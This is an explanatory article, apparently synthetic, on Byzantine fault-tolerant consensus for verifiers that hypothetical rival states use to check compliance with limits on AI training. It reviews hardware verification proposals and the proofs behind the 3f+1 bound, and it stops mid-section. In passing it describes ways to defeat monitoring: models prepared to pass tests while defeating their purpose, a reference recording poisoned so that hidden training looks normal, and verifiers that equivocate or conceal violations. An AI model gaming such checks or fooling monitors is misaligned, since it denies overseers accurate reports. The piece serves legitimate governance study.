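# Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus among the verifiers of rival states

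## What is Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus, and why might rival states' verifiers need it?

Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus is the branch of distributed computing that studies how a group of computers can agree on one decision when some of them may fail in arbitrary ways, such as sending false messages, going silent, or sending different messages to different recipients. Some databases and many blockchains use its protocols. Rival states that want to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement face the same problem, though so far only in theory.

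Suppose two such states, A and B, have agreed to limit large AI training runs. Their limit is a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines as a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Each state runs a verifier, a system (here usually an AI system) that examines evidence and returns a verdict, in the simplest case "compliant" or "violation". Each verifier examines evidence from the other state's data centres, and also the evidence about its own state, so that the state can answer an accusation. One month, A's verifier returns "violation" for one of B's computing clusters, while B's verifier returns "compliant" for the same cluster and month.

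Several explanations fit. B may have trained a model it had promised not to train and set its verifier to hide this. A may want a pretext for leaving the agreement. An intruder may have altered one of the two systems. Or both verifiers may be working correctly but have received different logs, or weighed the same logs differently. A third party who sees only the two verdicts cannot tell these cases apart, yet no one can order an inspection or close the case under the agreement without a single answer. The two states could add a neutral verifier that neither controls, but each would then have to consider whether the other had compromised it.

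A and B are hypothetical, and the United States and China have no such limit between them. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI and on a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Some of the pressure for an agreement that is easier to verify comes from industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a July 2026 letter in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The usual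 reason, given by Fortune (2026), is that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want neutral checks that hold everyone to the same rules.

### Who builds the checking equipment, and how far it has got

A state has good reasons to want its own verifier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage. If state A relied on a verifier built by its rival, state B, a false "compliant" result would therefore harm A. Inspecting B's hardware would not remove this worry. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found no single technique that gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. Such an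 adversary could tamper with the chip's design or swap a component inside its package, and nobody can patch such flaws once the chip is in use.

The need for secrecy supports the same conclusion. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a verifier's tests may be sensitive, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge. A state that has seen the tests beforehand can also prepare its models to pass them while defeating their purpose.

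Proposals from 2025 and 2026 make different assumptions about who controls the equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state being examined the Prover and the state examining it the Verifier, and note that under some agreements each state is both. One of their schemes puts narrow-purpose hardware inside data centres and uses a separate data centre, which both sides have checked, to run tests on private data without exposing it. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking. Security features inside AI chips would offer the closest view of what the chips do, but they leave both states dependent on chip suppliers they may not trust. Both sides would vet the network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. Analogue sensors such as power meters would feed a computing cluster that both sides physically secure. The other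 three layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. A state can spy without anyone's permission, but third parties find its conclusions hard to check.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid requiring both sides to trust the same processor. They would place a device on the lines between a data centre and the outside world, with some parts trusted by the Prover and others by the Verifier. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light and do no computing, would give each side a copy of what the other side's parts send out. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement, in which both parties need to trust only analogue components simple enough to inspect.

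Most of this equipment is meant to produce evidence that both sides accept as genuine. Reaching a single verdict from that evidence is a separate task, which some of the technical literature deliberately leaves to others. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish an agreement's rules, the institutions that resolve disputes under it, and the mechanisms that check compliance, but study only the mechanisms. Cankaya and colleagues likewise set aside the question of whether a recorded computation broke a rule.

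Human inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* rates periodic or surprise visits to data centres as deployable now. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which involve destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet use automated checks to verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

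Pilots have begun since then. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that checks declared work by recomputing it. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes the failures as well as the successes. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose was still a design when they published it in mid-2026. They expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

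The newest results concern single components. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, using a coil that works without the operator's help. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for every chip in a cluster of 10,000, there would be about 27,000 false alarms a day, and someone would have to decide which ones mattered. The method also depends on an honest reference recording of permitted work. An operator who trains a model during that recording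 can make the monitor treat training as normal, so that it may later miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong.

These advances do not yet give A and B a working verification regime. Their agreement caps training without banning it, and Lui (2026) argues in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that a cap is probably harder to check than a rule that chips may only run permitted, finished models. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy; a treaty to pause training signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also describe some of the available mechanisms as more mature than others and call for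 more research and testing.

The running example assumes that both states know where all the relevant data centres are, though finding them is a large difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations come to need less computing, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

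### The consensus problem

In distributed computing, the verifiers of A, B and any neutral party are called participants (or nodes, processes, replicas or generals). They exchange messages under a protocol, a set of rules for what each participant sends, to whom, and when it decides.

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which presents the problem as a story about generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. Lamport borrowed the generals from an older puzzle without traitors, in which two generals can communicate only through messengers who might never arrive. He first made his generals Albanian, but changed them after a colleague remarked that Albanians outside Albania might take offence.

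A participant that follows the protocol throughout is correct, and any other is faulty. The mildest fault commonly considered is the crash fault, in which a participant follows the protocol until it stops permanently, as B's verifier would if its building permanently lost power. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol, including silence, false statements and collusion with other faulty participants. One form is equivocation, which means telling different participants different things when the protocol calls for one message to all, as when B's verifier reports "violation" to A and "compliant" to a neutral verifier. Byzantine faults are defined by behaviour alone, so a departure counts whether it results from a programming error, a break-in or an order from B's government.

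In a protocol with n participants, f is the largest number of faulty ones it is designed to tolerate. The actual number of faulty participants may be lower, but if it is higher, the protocol's guarantees no longer hold. The best-known result in the field, the 3f + 1 rule, is that tolerating f Byzantine participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total, under certain assumptions about messages and timing.

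A consensus protocol must have three properties. Agreement means that no two correct participants decide differently. A protocol that tells each verifier to adopt its own first verdict as final fails agreement whenever two correct verifiers start from different verdicts. Validity ties the decision to the inputs, for example by requiring that if all correct participants start with the same value, they decide on that value. A protocol that always decides "compliant", whatever the evidence, fails validity. Termination means that every correct participant eventually decides. A protocol that tells everyone to wait until all n participants have sent the same verdict fails termination, since one silent or dissenting participant can hold up the rest forever.

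Each of these bad protocols has the other two properties. The one that always decides "compliant" keeps the group in agreement and finishes at once. The one that waits for unanimity never produces conflicting decisions and never overrides a verdict that all correct participants share. Any one or two of the properties are easy to achieve, but it is hard to guarantee all three when up to f participants may deviate from the protocol in any way.

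### Timing, signatures and commitments

What a group can achieve depends heavily on how long messages can take to arrive. Communication is synchronous if every message arrives within a known time. For example, A and B might agree that each verifier must answer within 24 hours over a line that both sides trust. If B's answer has not arrived by then, A can treat B's verifier as faulty. In an asynchronous system, messages between correct participants eventually arrive, but there is no limit on the delay, so A can never tell whether B's verifier has stopped or its message is just slow. In a partially synchronous system, there is a limit on the delay, but it holds only after some unknown moment. For example, an attack on the network or a diplomatic crisis might hold up messages for an unpredictable period before normal service returns.

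Digital signatures help establish who said what. The owner of a secret key uses it to attach a short string to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the string fits both the key and the message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. If B's verifier signs "compliant", A can pass the signed verdict to a neutral verifier, which can confirm where it came from without relying on A's word. B's verifier can still sign a false verdict or two contradictory ones, but anyone who obtains both contradictory verdicts has proof of equivocation.

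A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data and keeps it hidden until later. In a common form, B takes a log m and a random number r, uses a public function H to compute a short fingerprint c = H(m, r), and gives A only c. A has no practical way to learn m from c. To open the commitment later, B reveals m and r, and A checks whether H(m, r) equals c. B cannot substitute a less incriminating log, because finding another pair with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. In a realistic scheme, B would open the log only inside a secured facility, so that A learns only the result of the check.

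Cankaya and colleagues apply this to all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. The Verifier receives a stream of fingerprints and later challenges the Prover to produce the data behind a random sample of them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 challenges succeed about 96% of the time, however much traffic there was. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method by which a provider commits to an AI model and then proves that each response came from that model. It suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. A commitment cannot show that the data were true when B committed to them.

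### What the theory takes for granted

Classical consensus protocols rest on assumptions that engineers can often arrange and that states might not be able to.

The protocol assumes a fixed list of members that everyone knows. The owner of a computer system can write this list into a configuration file, but A and B would have to negotiate theirs, including who counts as neutral and whether one state may enter several verifiers.

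Every guarantee of a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol assumes that at most f participants are faulty, and running the protocol cannot establish that this is true. The operator of a server network can keep machines apart and run different software on them, which makes them less likely to fail together, and then choose f with some margin. Neither A nor B has a comparable basis for estimating how many of the other verifiers would cheat.

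Designers of Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols don't need to consider participants' motives. They allow for every possible misbehaviour by faulty participants, including the most damaging combination, and assume that correct participants follow the protocol even when the result goes against them. But a state's verifier has an owner with a stake in the verdict, who can have it break the rules in the one case that matters after obeying them for years.

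In a replicated database, every correct copy runs the same deterministic program, so if two copies receive the same instructions in the same order and produce different results, at least one of them is faulty. Verifiers that rival states built separately, however, could receive an identical record of the current drawn by B's cluster and return opposite verdicts even though both followed the protocol. Validity, as defined above, would not determine which verdict should win, because it constrains the outcome only when all correct participants begin with the same value.

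## Why does it take 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones?

The 3f + 1 rule came out of research on flight-control computers. In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, so their safety would depend on a computer. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a machine that SRI International, a Californian research institute, was developing for such aircraft. Several processors ran each critical task independently, and the system took the majority result, typically two out of three.

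The processors had to keep their clocks roughly in step. In the traditional method, each of three clocks reads all three and resets itself to the median. Wensley and colleagues showed how this can fail even when only one clock is faulty. Suppose clock 1 reads 10 milliseconds and clock 2 reads 12, while the faulty clock 3 shows 9 to clock 1 and 13 to clock 2. Clock 1 then has readings of 9, 10 and 12, and clock 2 has 10, 12 and 13. Each clock's own reading is the median, so neither changes, and the two good clocks slowly drift apart until the system fails. No better algorithm exists for three clocks if one of them may behave arbitrarily. The SRI team found one for four clocks and generalised it to M faulty clocks out of N whenever N is greater than 3M.

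Even without sabotage, a clock can show different times to different observers, because two detectors may register a degraded electrical pulse at slightly different moments. The designers prepared for the worst possible behaviour because the failure rates they were aiming for were too low to measure by testing. They could ignore only faults they could prove were sufficiently improbable. Rival states have a simpler reason to prepare for the worst, since each suspects the other of wanting to cheat.

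In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that a group of processors exchanging ordinary messages in pairs can reach agreement despite f faulty members if and only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one. He credits Shostak with the four-processor solution and the impossibility proof, and Pease with the solution for larger groups.

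NASA and a US ballistic missile defence centre funded the 1980 work. In the 1982 paper on the Byzantine generals, Lamport and colleagues discuss a missile-defence system with several computing sites, designed to survive the loss of some of them in a nuclear attack. A malfunctioning radar might give those sites different readings. Connecting them all to the radar by the same wire would not solve this, because a faulty radar could send a borderline signal that some sites read as 0 and others as 1. The same could in principle happen to A and B if they shared a sensor or split a beam of light between them.

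### One commander and several lieutenants

The 1982 paper breaks agreement down into a smaller problem. One participant, the commander, sends an order to the other n − 1, the lieutenants. Faulty participants are traitors and correct ones are loyal. A solution must meet two "interactive consistency" conditions:

- **IC1:** all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

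IC2 has no force when the commander is a traitor, but the loyal lieutenants must still act together.

A group that can meet both conditions can also reach consensus. Each verifier takes a turn as commander and sends its own verdict to the others. IC1 ensures that all correct verifiers get the same list of n verdicts, and IC2 ensures that the entries for correct verifiers are the ones they sent. If the correct verifiers then apply the same rule to the list, such as taking the majority, they reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can change a majority only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for the question of whether B trained a forbidden model, which has a correct answer.

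Conversely, a working consensus protocol would let the verifiers solve the commander's problem. The commander could send its verdict to everyone, and they could run the protocol on whatever each of them received. Validity would then guarantee IC2, and agreement would guarantee IC1. So a proof that no group of a certain size can solve the commander's problem also rules out consensus for groups of that size.

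The results below assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the recipient can tell when an expected message is missing. The last assumption requires a synchronous system. The messages are "oral", meaning the sender has complete control over their contents. A verifier relaying another's message can therefore misquote it, and the recipient cannot check. Signatures, covered in the next section, prevent this.

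### Why three participants cannot tolerate one traitor

Suppose a neutral verifier, N, has examined one of B's computing clusters and must report its verdict to A's verifier and B's verifier. N is the commander and the other two are lieutenants. At most one of the three is faulty, and the correct ones don't know which.

In one scenario, B's verifier is faulty. N sends "violation" to both lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. B's verifier falsely tells A's verifier that N sent it "compliant". Since N is correct, IC2 requires A's verifier to adopt "violation".

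In another scenario, N is faulty and sends "violation" to A's verifier and "compliant" to B's verifier. When the two verifiers tell each other what they received, B's verifier truthfully reports that N sent it "compliant".

In both cases, A's verifier receives "violation" from N and a statement from B's verifier that N sent "compliant". Because the messages are the same, any rule A's verifier follows must produce the same answer. That answer has to be "violation" when B's verifier is the liar, so A's verifier will also adopt "violation" when N is the liar.

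B's verifier has the same problem. If N sends it "compliant" and A's verifier reports receiving "violation", N may be correct and A's verifier may be lying, so IC2 requires B's verifier to adopt "compliant". Therefore, when N sends "violation" to A's verifier and "compliant" to B's, each adopts the verdict it received. Both are correct participants, so their opposite decisions break IC1.

In the lecture slides *Byzantine Agreement*, Blanton (2026) asks why a lieutenant can't simply believe the commander. That rule satisfies IC2, but it lets a faulty N make A's and B's verifiers reach different decisions. If the lieutenants instead decided "compliant" whenever reports conflicted, a faulty N could no longer do this, but B's verifier could cancel any true report of a violation with a single lie.

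Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious" of this argument, although its conclusion is correct. They had seen equally plausible proofs of false results, and knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to mistakes than in this one. One obvious gap is that the lieutenants above exchange reports only once, and further rounds of questions might expose the liar.

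The proof by Pease and colleagues closes this gap. It describes a history of the exchange as a complete record of who told whom what, including statements such as "q told p that r told q that its value was v", nested to any depth. It therefore covers protocols with any number of rounds, even infinitely many. The proof also deals directly with larger groups. If n is at most 3f, the participants can be divided into three groups, X, Y and Z, with no more than f members each, so that all the members of any one group might be faulty. The proof then constructs three histories:

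- **Y is faulty.** The members of Z are correct and hold "violation". The members of X must record "violation" for them.
- **X is faulty.** The members of Z are correct and hold "compliant". The members of Y must record "compliant" for them.
- **Z is faulty.** Its members treat X as they would in the history where Y is faulty, and treat Y as they would in the history where X is faulty.

When Y's members are faulty, they send X whatever they would truthfully have sent if Z had been the faulty group, and X's members do the same to Y when X is faulty. X therefore receives identical messages whether Y or Z is faulty, and Y receives identical messages whether X or Z is faulty. So when Z is faulty, X must record "violation" for Z's members and Y must record "compliant". X and Y are both correct in that history and should have recorded the same thing, so no protocol can work. Further questions don't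 help, because a faulty group can answer each one as it would have in the other history.

### From three participants to 3f

Lamport and colleagues give a shorter proof of the general result that relies on the three-participant case. Suppose a protocol let six participants tolerate two faulty ones. Three computers could run it, each simulating two participants. If one computer were faulty, at most two simulated participants would be faulty, which the protocol could tolerate. The correct participants would still agree, and each correct computer could adopt the decision of the two it was simulating. Three computers would then tolerate one faulty computer, which is impossible, so the six-participant protocol cannot exist.

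The same reasoning works for every f. If a protocol for 3f or fewer participants could survive f faults, three computers could run it by simulating at most f participants each, and one faulty computer would account for at most f faulty participants. The argument requires at least three participants, because with two there is only one lieutenant, who has no other lieutenant to disagree with, and IC1 and IC2 are trivial to meet. Meeting them does not establish that two rival verifiers can settle a dispute.

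### Would approximate agreement be easier?

Two verifiers might disagree less sharply about a quantity than about a verdict, so A and B could ask theirs to estimate how much computing a cluster used and accept any answers that were close enough. Lamport and colleagues show that, in their setting, this requires no fewer participants than exact agreement.

In their version, the commander sends a time of attack. All loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another, and if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time in the order. Suppose three generals had a method of doing this despite one traitor. They could use it to agree exactly on whether to attack or retreat. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and each lieutenant would follow these steps:

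1. If the time obtained is 1:10 or earlier, attack. If it is 1:50 or later, retreat.
2. If it is between those times, ask the other lieutenant for a decision. If the other has already decided, do the same. Otherwise, retreat.

If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant receives a time within ten minutes of 1:00 or 2:00, whichever was ordered, and so decides correctly at the first step. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times differ by at most ten minutes, so one cannot have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later. They therefore always act together. Either both make the same decision at the first step, or one decides and the other asks and copies that decision, or neither decides and both retreat.

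This would be an exact solution for three generals with one traitor. No such solution exists, so the approximate method cannot exist either. The simulation argument extends the result to 3f participants with f traitors. For A and B, the ten-minute margin could instead be ten per cent of a compute estimate. They would need as many verifiers to agree on an estimate as on a verdict, as long as one faulty verifier could still give different figures to different recipients.

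### How four participants tolerate one traitor

Lamport and colleagues also give a protocol, the oral-message algorithm, that works with 3f + 1 participants. For f = 1 it takes two rounds. The commander sends its order to each lieutenant, and each lieutenant then tells the others what it received. Every lieutenant then has three reports of the order, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and adopts the majority.

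Suppose A, B and N add a second neutral verifier, M. N is again the commander. If B's verifier is the faulty one, the exchange might go as follows:

1. N sends "violation" to A's verifier, B's verifier and M.
2. A's verifier tells B's verifier and M that it received "violation". M tells A's verifier and B's verifier the same. B's verifier tells both of the others that it received "compliant".
3. A's verifier has "violation" from N, "violation" from M and "compliant" from B's verifier, so it adopts "violation". M has "violation" from N, "violation" from A's verifier and "compliant" from B's verifier, and also adopts "violation".

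The result would be the same if B's verifier had lied to only one of the correct lieutenants or sent nothing, because it supplies only one of the three reports that each of them counts.

Now suppose that N is faulty, and sends "violation" to A's verifier but "compliant" to B's verifier and M. All three lieutenants are correct, so each truthfully passes on what it received:

| Lieutenant | Received from N | Received from the other lieutenants | Majority |
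|---|---|---|---|
| A's verifier | violation | compliant (B's verifier), compliant (M) | compliant |
| B's verifier | compliant | violation (A's verifier), compliant (M) | compliant |
| M | compliant | violation (A's verifier), compliant (B's verifier) | compliant |

The lieutenants hold the same three reports in a different order, so they must reach the same majority. N could choose which verdict they recorded for it, but it could not make them record different ones. In a full round of consensus, that verdict would be one entry in a list of four, next to the verdicts that A's verifier, B's verifier and M sent when each was commander.

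If a faulty N stays silent, or if there are more than two possible verdicts and no majority among the reports, the lieutenants need a default that they chose in advance. In the Byzantine generals problem, the default is to retreat. A and B would have to negotiate theirs, and they could well disagree about whether a missing report should count as "compliant", "violation" or no verdict.

The fourth participant breaks a tie between conflicting reports. With n = 3, a lieutenant has two reports of the commander's order, and a single liar can make them conflict. With n = 4 and a correct commander, the lieutenant has three reports, and a single liar controls only one of them.

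### Larger groups and their cost

One round of relaying is not enough when f = 2. If B's verifier and N are both faulty, B's verifier could tell A's verifier that N sent "violation" and tell M that N sent "compliant". The correct lieutenants would then hold different lists and might reach different majorities. Before taking a majority, they need to agree on what each lieutenant claims to have received. Agreeing on each claim is the commander's problem again, with that lieutenant as commander and the original commander left out.

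The algorithm solves it by calling itself. OM(0) is the simplest version, in which the commander sends an order and each lieutenant uses whatever arrives, or the default if nothing does. For m greater than 0, OM(m) has three steps:

1. The commander sends its order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant acts as commander in OM(m − 1), to send the order it received to the other n − 2 lieutenants.
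3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the order it received directly and the orders it obtained from the others in step 2.

To tolerate f traitors, the participants run OM(f). The two-round exchange among A's verifier, B's verifier, N and M was OM(1).

The case of n = 7 and f = 2 shows why this works. Suppose first that the commander is faulty. Then at most one of the six lieutenants is faulty, and they run OM(1) among themselves, which needs only four participants to tolerate one traitor. All correct lieutenants therefore obtain the same list and take the same majority.

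Suppose instead that the commander is correct. Both traitors may now be among the six lieutenants, which is more than OM(1) can generally handle. But here the lieutenants only need part of its guarantee, that each correct lieutenant's relayed order reaches the other correct ones intact. Lamport and colleagues prove that OM(m) delivers a correct commander's order despite k traitors as long as there are more than 2k + m participants. With m = 1 and k = 2, that requires at least six participants, and there are six lieutenants. Each correct lieutenant therefore gets at least four true reports out of six and adopts the commander's order. The general proof repeats these two steps for each higher value of f.

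The number of messages grows very quickly with the number of traitors. For one commander, the last round alone can take (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. In the smallest possible groups, that is 6 messages for one traitor, 120 for two, 3,024 for three and 95,040 for four. If every participant takes a turn as commander, these figures are n times as large. Participants can reduce the count by combining messages, and later algorithms need far fewer, growing only polynomially in n.

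The number of rounds is harder to reduce. The algorithm takes f + 1 rounds, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that any solution for f traitors can need that many. If each verifier had 24 hours to reply, as in the earlier example, tolerating one faulty verifier would take two days and tolerating two would take three. The delay and a few hundred short messages would cause A and B little trouble, but finding four or seven verifiers that both states accept would probably be harder.

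They would also need a direct line between every pair of participants, including A's verifier and B's, because the oral-message algorithm requires this when there are exactly 3f + 1. A broken line has the same effect as a fault in one of the two participants it connects, so it counts toward the f faults the algorithm can tolerate.

### Why quorums have to overlap

The arguments so far rely on messages arriving on time. Another derivation of the 3f + 1 rule drops this assumption and is based on how many replies a participant can wait for before it acts. Castro and Liskov (2002) use it in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* to explain the size of the groups that run their protocol. The protocol stays consistent even when there is no reliable limit on message delays.

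Of n participants, up to f may be faulty and may never reply. A participant that waits to hear from more than n − f participants, including itself, might therefore wait forever, so n − f matching statements have to be enough for a decision. A set of n − f participants is called a quorum. Any two quorums have 2(n − f) members in total, counting shared members twice. Since there are only n participants, at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f of them must belong to both quorums.

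These shared members prevent two conflicting decisions as long as at least one of them is correct, because a correct participant will not support both "violation" and "compliant". But the f participants outside a quorum may be correct ones whose messages are late, so all f faulty participants could be in the overlap. To guarantee that the overlap includes a correct participant, it must have more than f members. This requires n − 2f > f, or n > 3f, so the smallest possible n is 3f + 1.

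With three verifiers and f = 1, two matching statements make a quorum. Suppose A's verifier has honestly concluded "violation", B's verifier has honestly concluded "compliant", and the line between them is down. N, which is faulty, tells A's verifier "violation" and B's verifier "compliant". A's and B's verifiers now each have two matching statements, including their own, and declare the case closed with opposite results. N is the only member of both quorums. Requiring all three statements to match would prevent this, but a single silent verifier could then block every decision.

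With four verifiers, a quorum needs three matching statements. If A's verifier, N and M all support "violation", N can still send "compliant" to B's verifier, but "compliant" then has only two supporters. It can't reach three because M is correct and won't send conflicting statements.

| Participants (n) | Faults to survive (f) | Quorum (n − f) | Smallest overlap (n − 2f) | Correct participants guaranteed in the overlap (n − 3f) |
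|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The same kind of counting appears in the 1980 paper, although its participants can rely on prompt delivery. In their general algorithm, Pease and colleagues look for sets of more than (n + f)/2 participants whose reports agree. Any two such sets share more than f members, so at least one shared member is correct.

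Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, gives a more memorable version of the argument. A participant can wait for only n − f replies, and up to f of those may come from faulty participants. To avoid being misled, it needs a majority of the replies to be honest, so f must be less than half of n − f, which again means f < n/3. He presents this as the intuition behind Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's theorem that, in a partially synchronous system, a deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement and validity at all times, and a decision once the network recovers, if and only if f < n/3.

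The theorem holds with or without signatures. In the three-verifier example, N doesn't need to forge or misquote anything, because it sends A's verifier and B's verifier different statements of its own, which they cannot compare in time. The proof with the commander and two lieutenants instead relies on a lieutenant being able to misreport what the commander said, and it holds even if every message arrives promptly. So neither signatures alone nor deadlines alone would bring the number below 3f + 1.

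The rule also means that tolerating each additional fault takes three more verifiers. Four, five or six verifiers can tolerate one fault, and seven can tolerate two. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) advise against running more than 3f + 1 copies of a service for a given f, because the extra copies add more and larger messages without improving resilience.

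## When do signatures, deadlines or trusted hardware lower that number?

The proof that three verifiers cannot tolerate one liar relies on B's verifier being able to misquote N, which digital signatures prevent. Lamport and colleagues analyze the case where nobody can forge a correct participant's signature, though faulty participants may share their secret keys and sign for one another. Their analysis still assumes that messages arrive within a known time.

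### How signatures expose a lying commander

N is again the commander, and A's and B's verifiers are the lieutenants. For one traitor, the signed-message algorithm has three steps:

1. N signs its verdict and sends it to both lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant forwards the signed verdict to the other.
3. Each lieutenant lists the different verdicts it has seen with N's signature. If there is exactly one, it adopts that verdict. If there are none or several, it applies a rule that both chose in advance, such as recording "no verdict".

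Suppose N is faulty and signs "violation" for A's verifier and "compliant" for B's. After the second step, each lieutenant holds both verdicts. They apply the same rule to the same list, so they reach the same result. They also know that N is faulty, because only N could have signed both.

Now suppose N is correct and B's verifier is faulty. N sends "violation" to both verifiers. B's verifier can send nothing, but it cannot show A's verifier a "compliant" message signed by N. A's verifier therefore has only "violation" on its list and correctly adopts it. Three participants can thus tolerate one traitor. Katz (2021) explains in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* that the earlier impossibility proof no longer applies because it needs faulty participants to imitate correct ones, and they cannot imitate a signature.

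The algorithm as described has a flaw, which Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, uses to introduce the full version. A faulty N could send nothing in the first round, then send a signed "violation" to A's verifier alone in the second. A's verifier would adopt "violation" with no time left to forward it, so B's verifier would receive nothing and record "no verdict".

The remedy is to require more signatures in each later round. Lieutenants add their signatures when they forward a verdict, and a verdict that arrives in round k counts only if k different participants have signed it, starting with the commander. In the second round, A's verifier would reject a "violation" signed by N alone. If B's verifier had also signed it, A's verifier would count it, and B's verifier would already have it.

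The same rule works for any f if the algorithm runs for f + 1 rounds. A verdict accepted in the last round carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one is from a correct participant, which sent the verdict to everyone else when it signed. All correct participants therefore finish with the same list, however many traitors there are. In practice, each forwards at most two different verdicts, since two are enough to prove that the commander is a traitor. The task is trivial unless at least two participants are correct, so the smallest group of interest has f + 2 members, which means three for one traitor and four for two.

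Signatures also reduce the number of lines the verifiers need. The correct participants only need to be able to reach one another through other correct participants, so not every pair needs a direct line. If A refused a direct line to B, four verifiers could still tolerate one traitor, because N or M could relay messages. The exchange would take three rounds instead of two. With only three verifiers, N would be the only link between A and B, and a faulty N could block their messages.

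### Could a cleverer protocol finish sooner?

Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, proved that f + 1 rounds are necessary as well as sufficient when there are more than f + 1 participants. They extended Fischer and Lynch's earlier bound, which covered only unsigned messages, to every kind of message. The bound holds even if faulty participants only fail to pass messages on.

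The proof assumes a protocol that finishes in f rounds, and builds a chain of possible histories. A correct commander sends "violation" in the first history and "compliant" in the last. For each pair of neighbouring histories, some correct participant cannot tell the two apart, so it must decide the same thing in both, and every other correct participant must decide the same as it does. The decision therefore stays the same along the whole chain, even though it should differ between the first history and the last.

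Protocols that make random choices can beat this limit on average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents one for 2f + 1 participants that takes ten rounds on average, whatever f is, if the adversary chooses the faulty participants in advance. That is valuable in a network of hundreds of computers, but a handful of verifiers tolerating one or two faults would do better with the deterministic protocol, which takes two or three rounds.

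### Who keeps the keys?

Katz stresses that every participant must hold the same list of public keys. If B gave A one public key for its verifier and gave N another, N would reject signed verdicts that A accepted, and A and N could no longer agree on which verdicts B's verifier had issued. A and B could prevent this by printing the keys in the agreement, though they would then need a procedure for replacing a lost or stolen key.

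The number of faulty verifiers also depends on who controls the secret keys. If B's government signs statements with its own verifier's key, that verifier counts as faulty. If B also obtains N's key, N counts as faulty too, even if its staff and software are honest, and a protocol designed for f = 1 loses its guarantee. Each state would therefore want to know who made the device that stores N's key and who can access it.

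Anyone who has seen a signed message can send it again, so Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering signed messages. If B's verifier signed only the word "compliant", someone could present January's verdict as June's. The signed text should name the cluster and the month.

### Why a joint verdict still needs an honest majority

The signed-message algorithm spreads one participant's statement, but combining everyone's verdicts into one decision is harder. Suppose a group of four verifiers must tolerate two faulty members. A's verifier and N report "violation", while B's verifier and M report "compliant". Everyone signs their messages, which all arrive on time.

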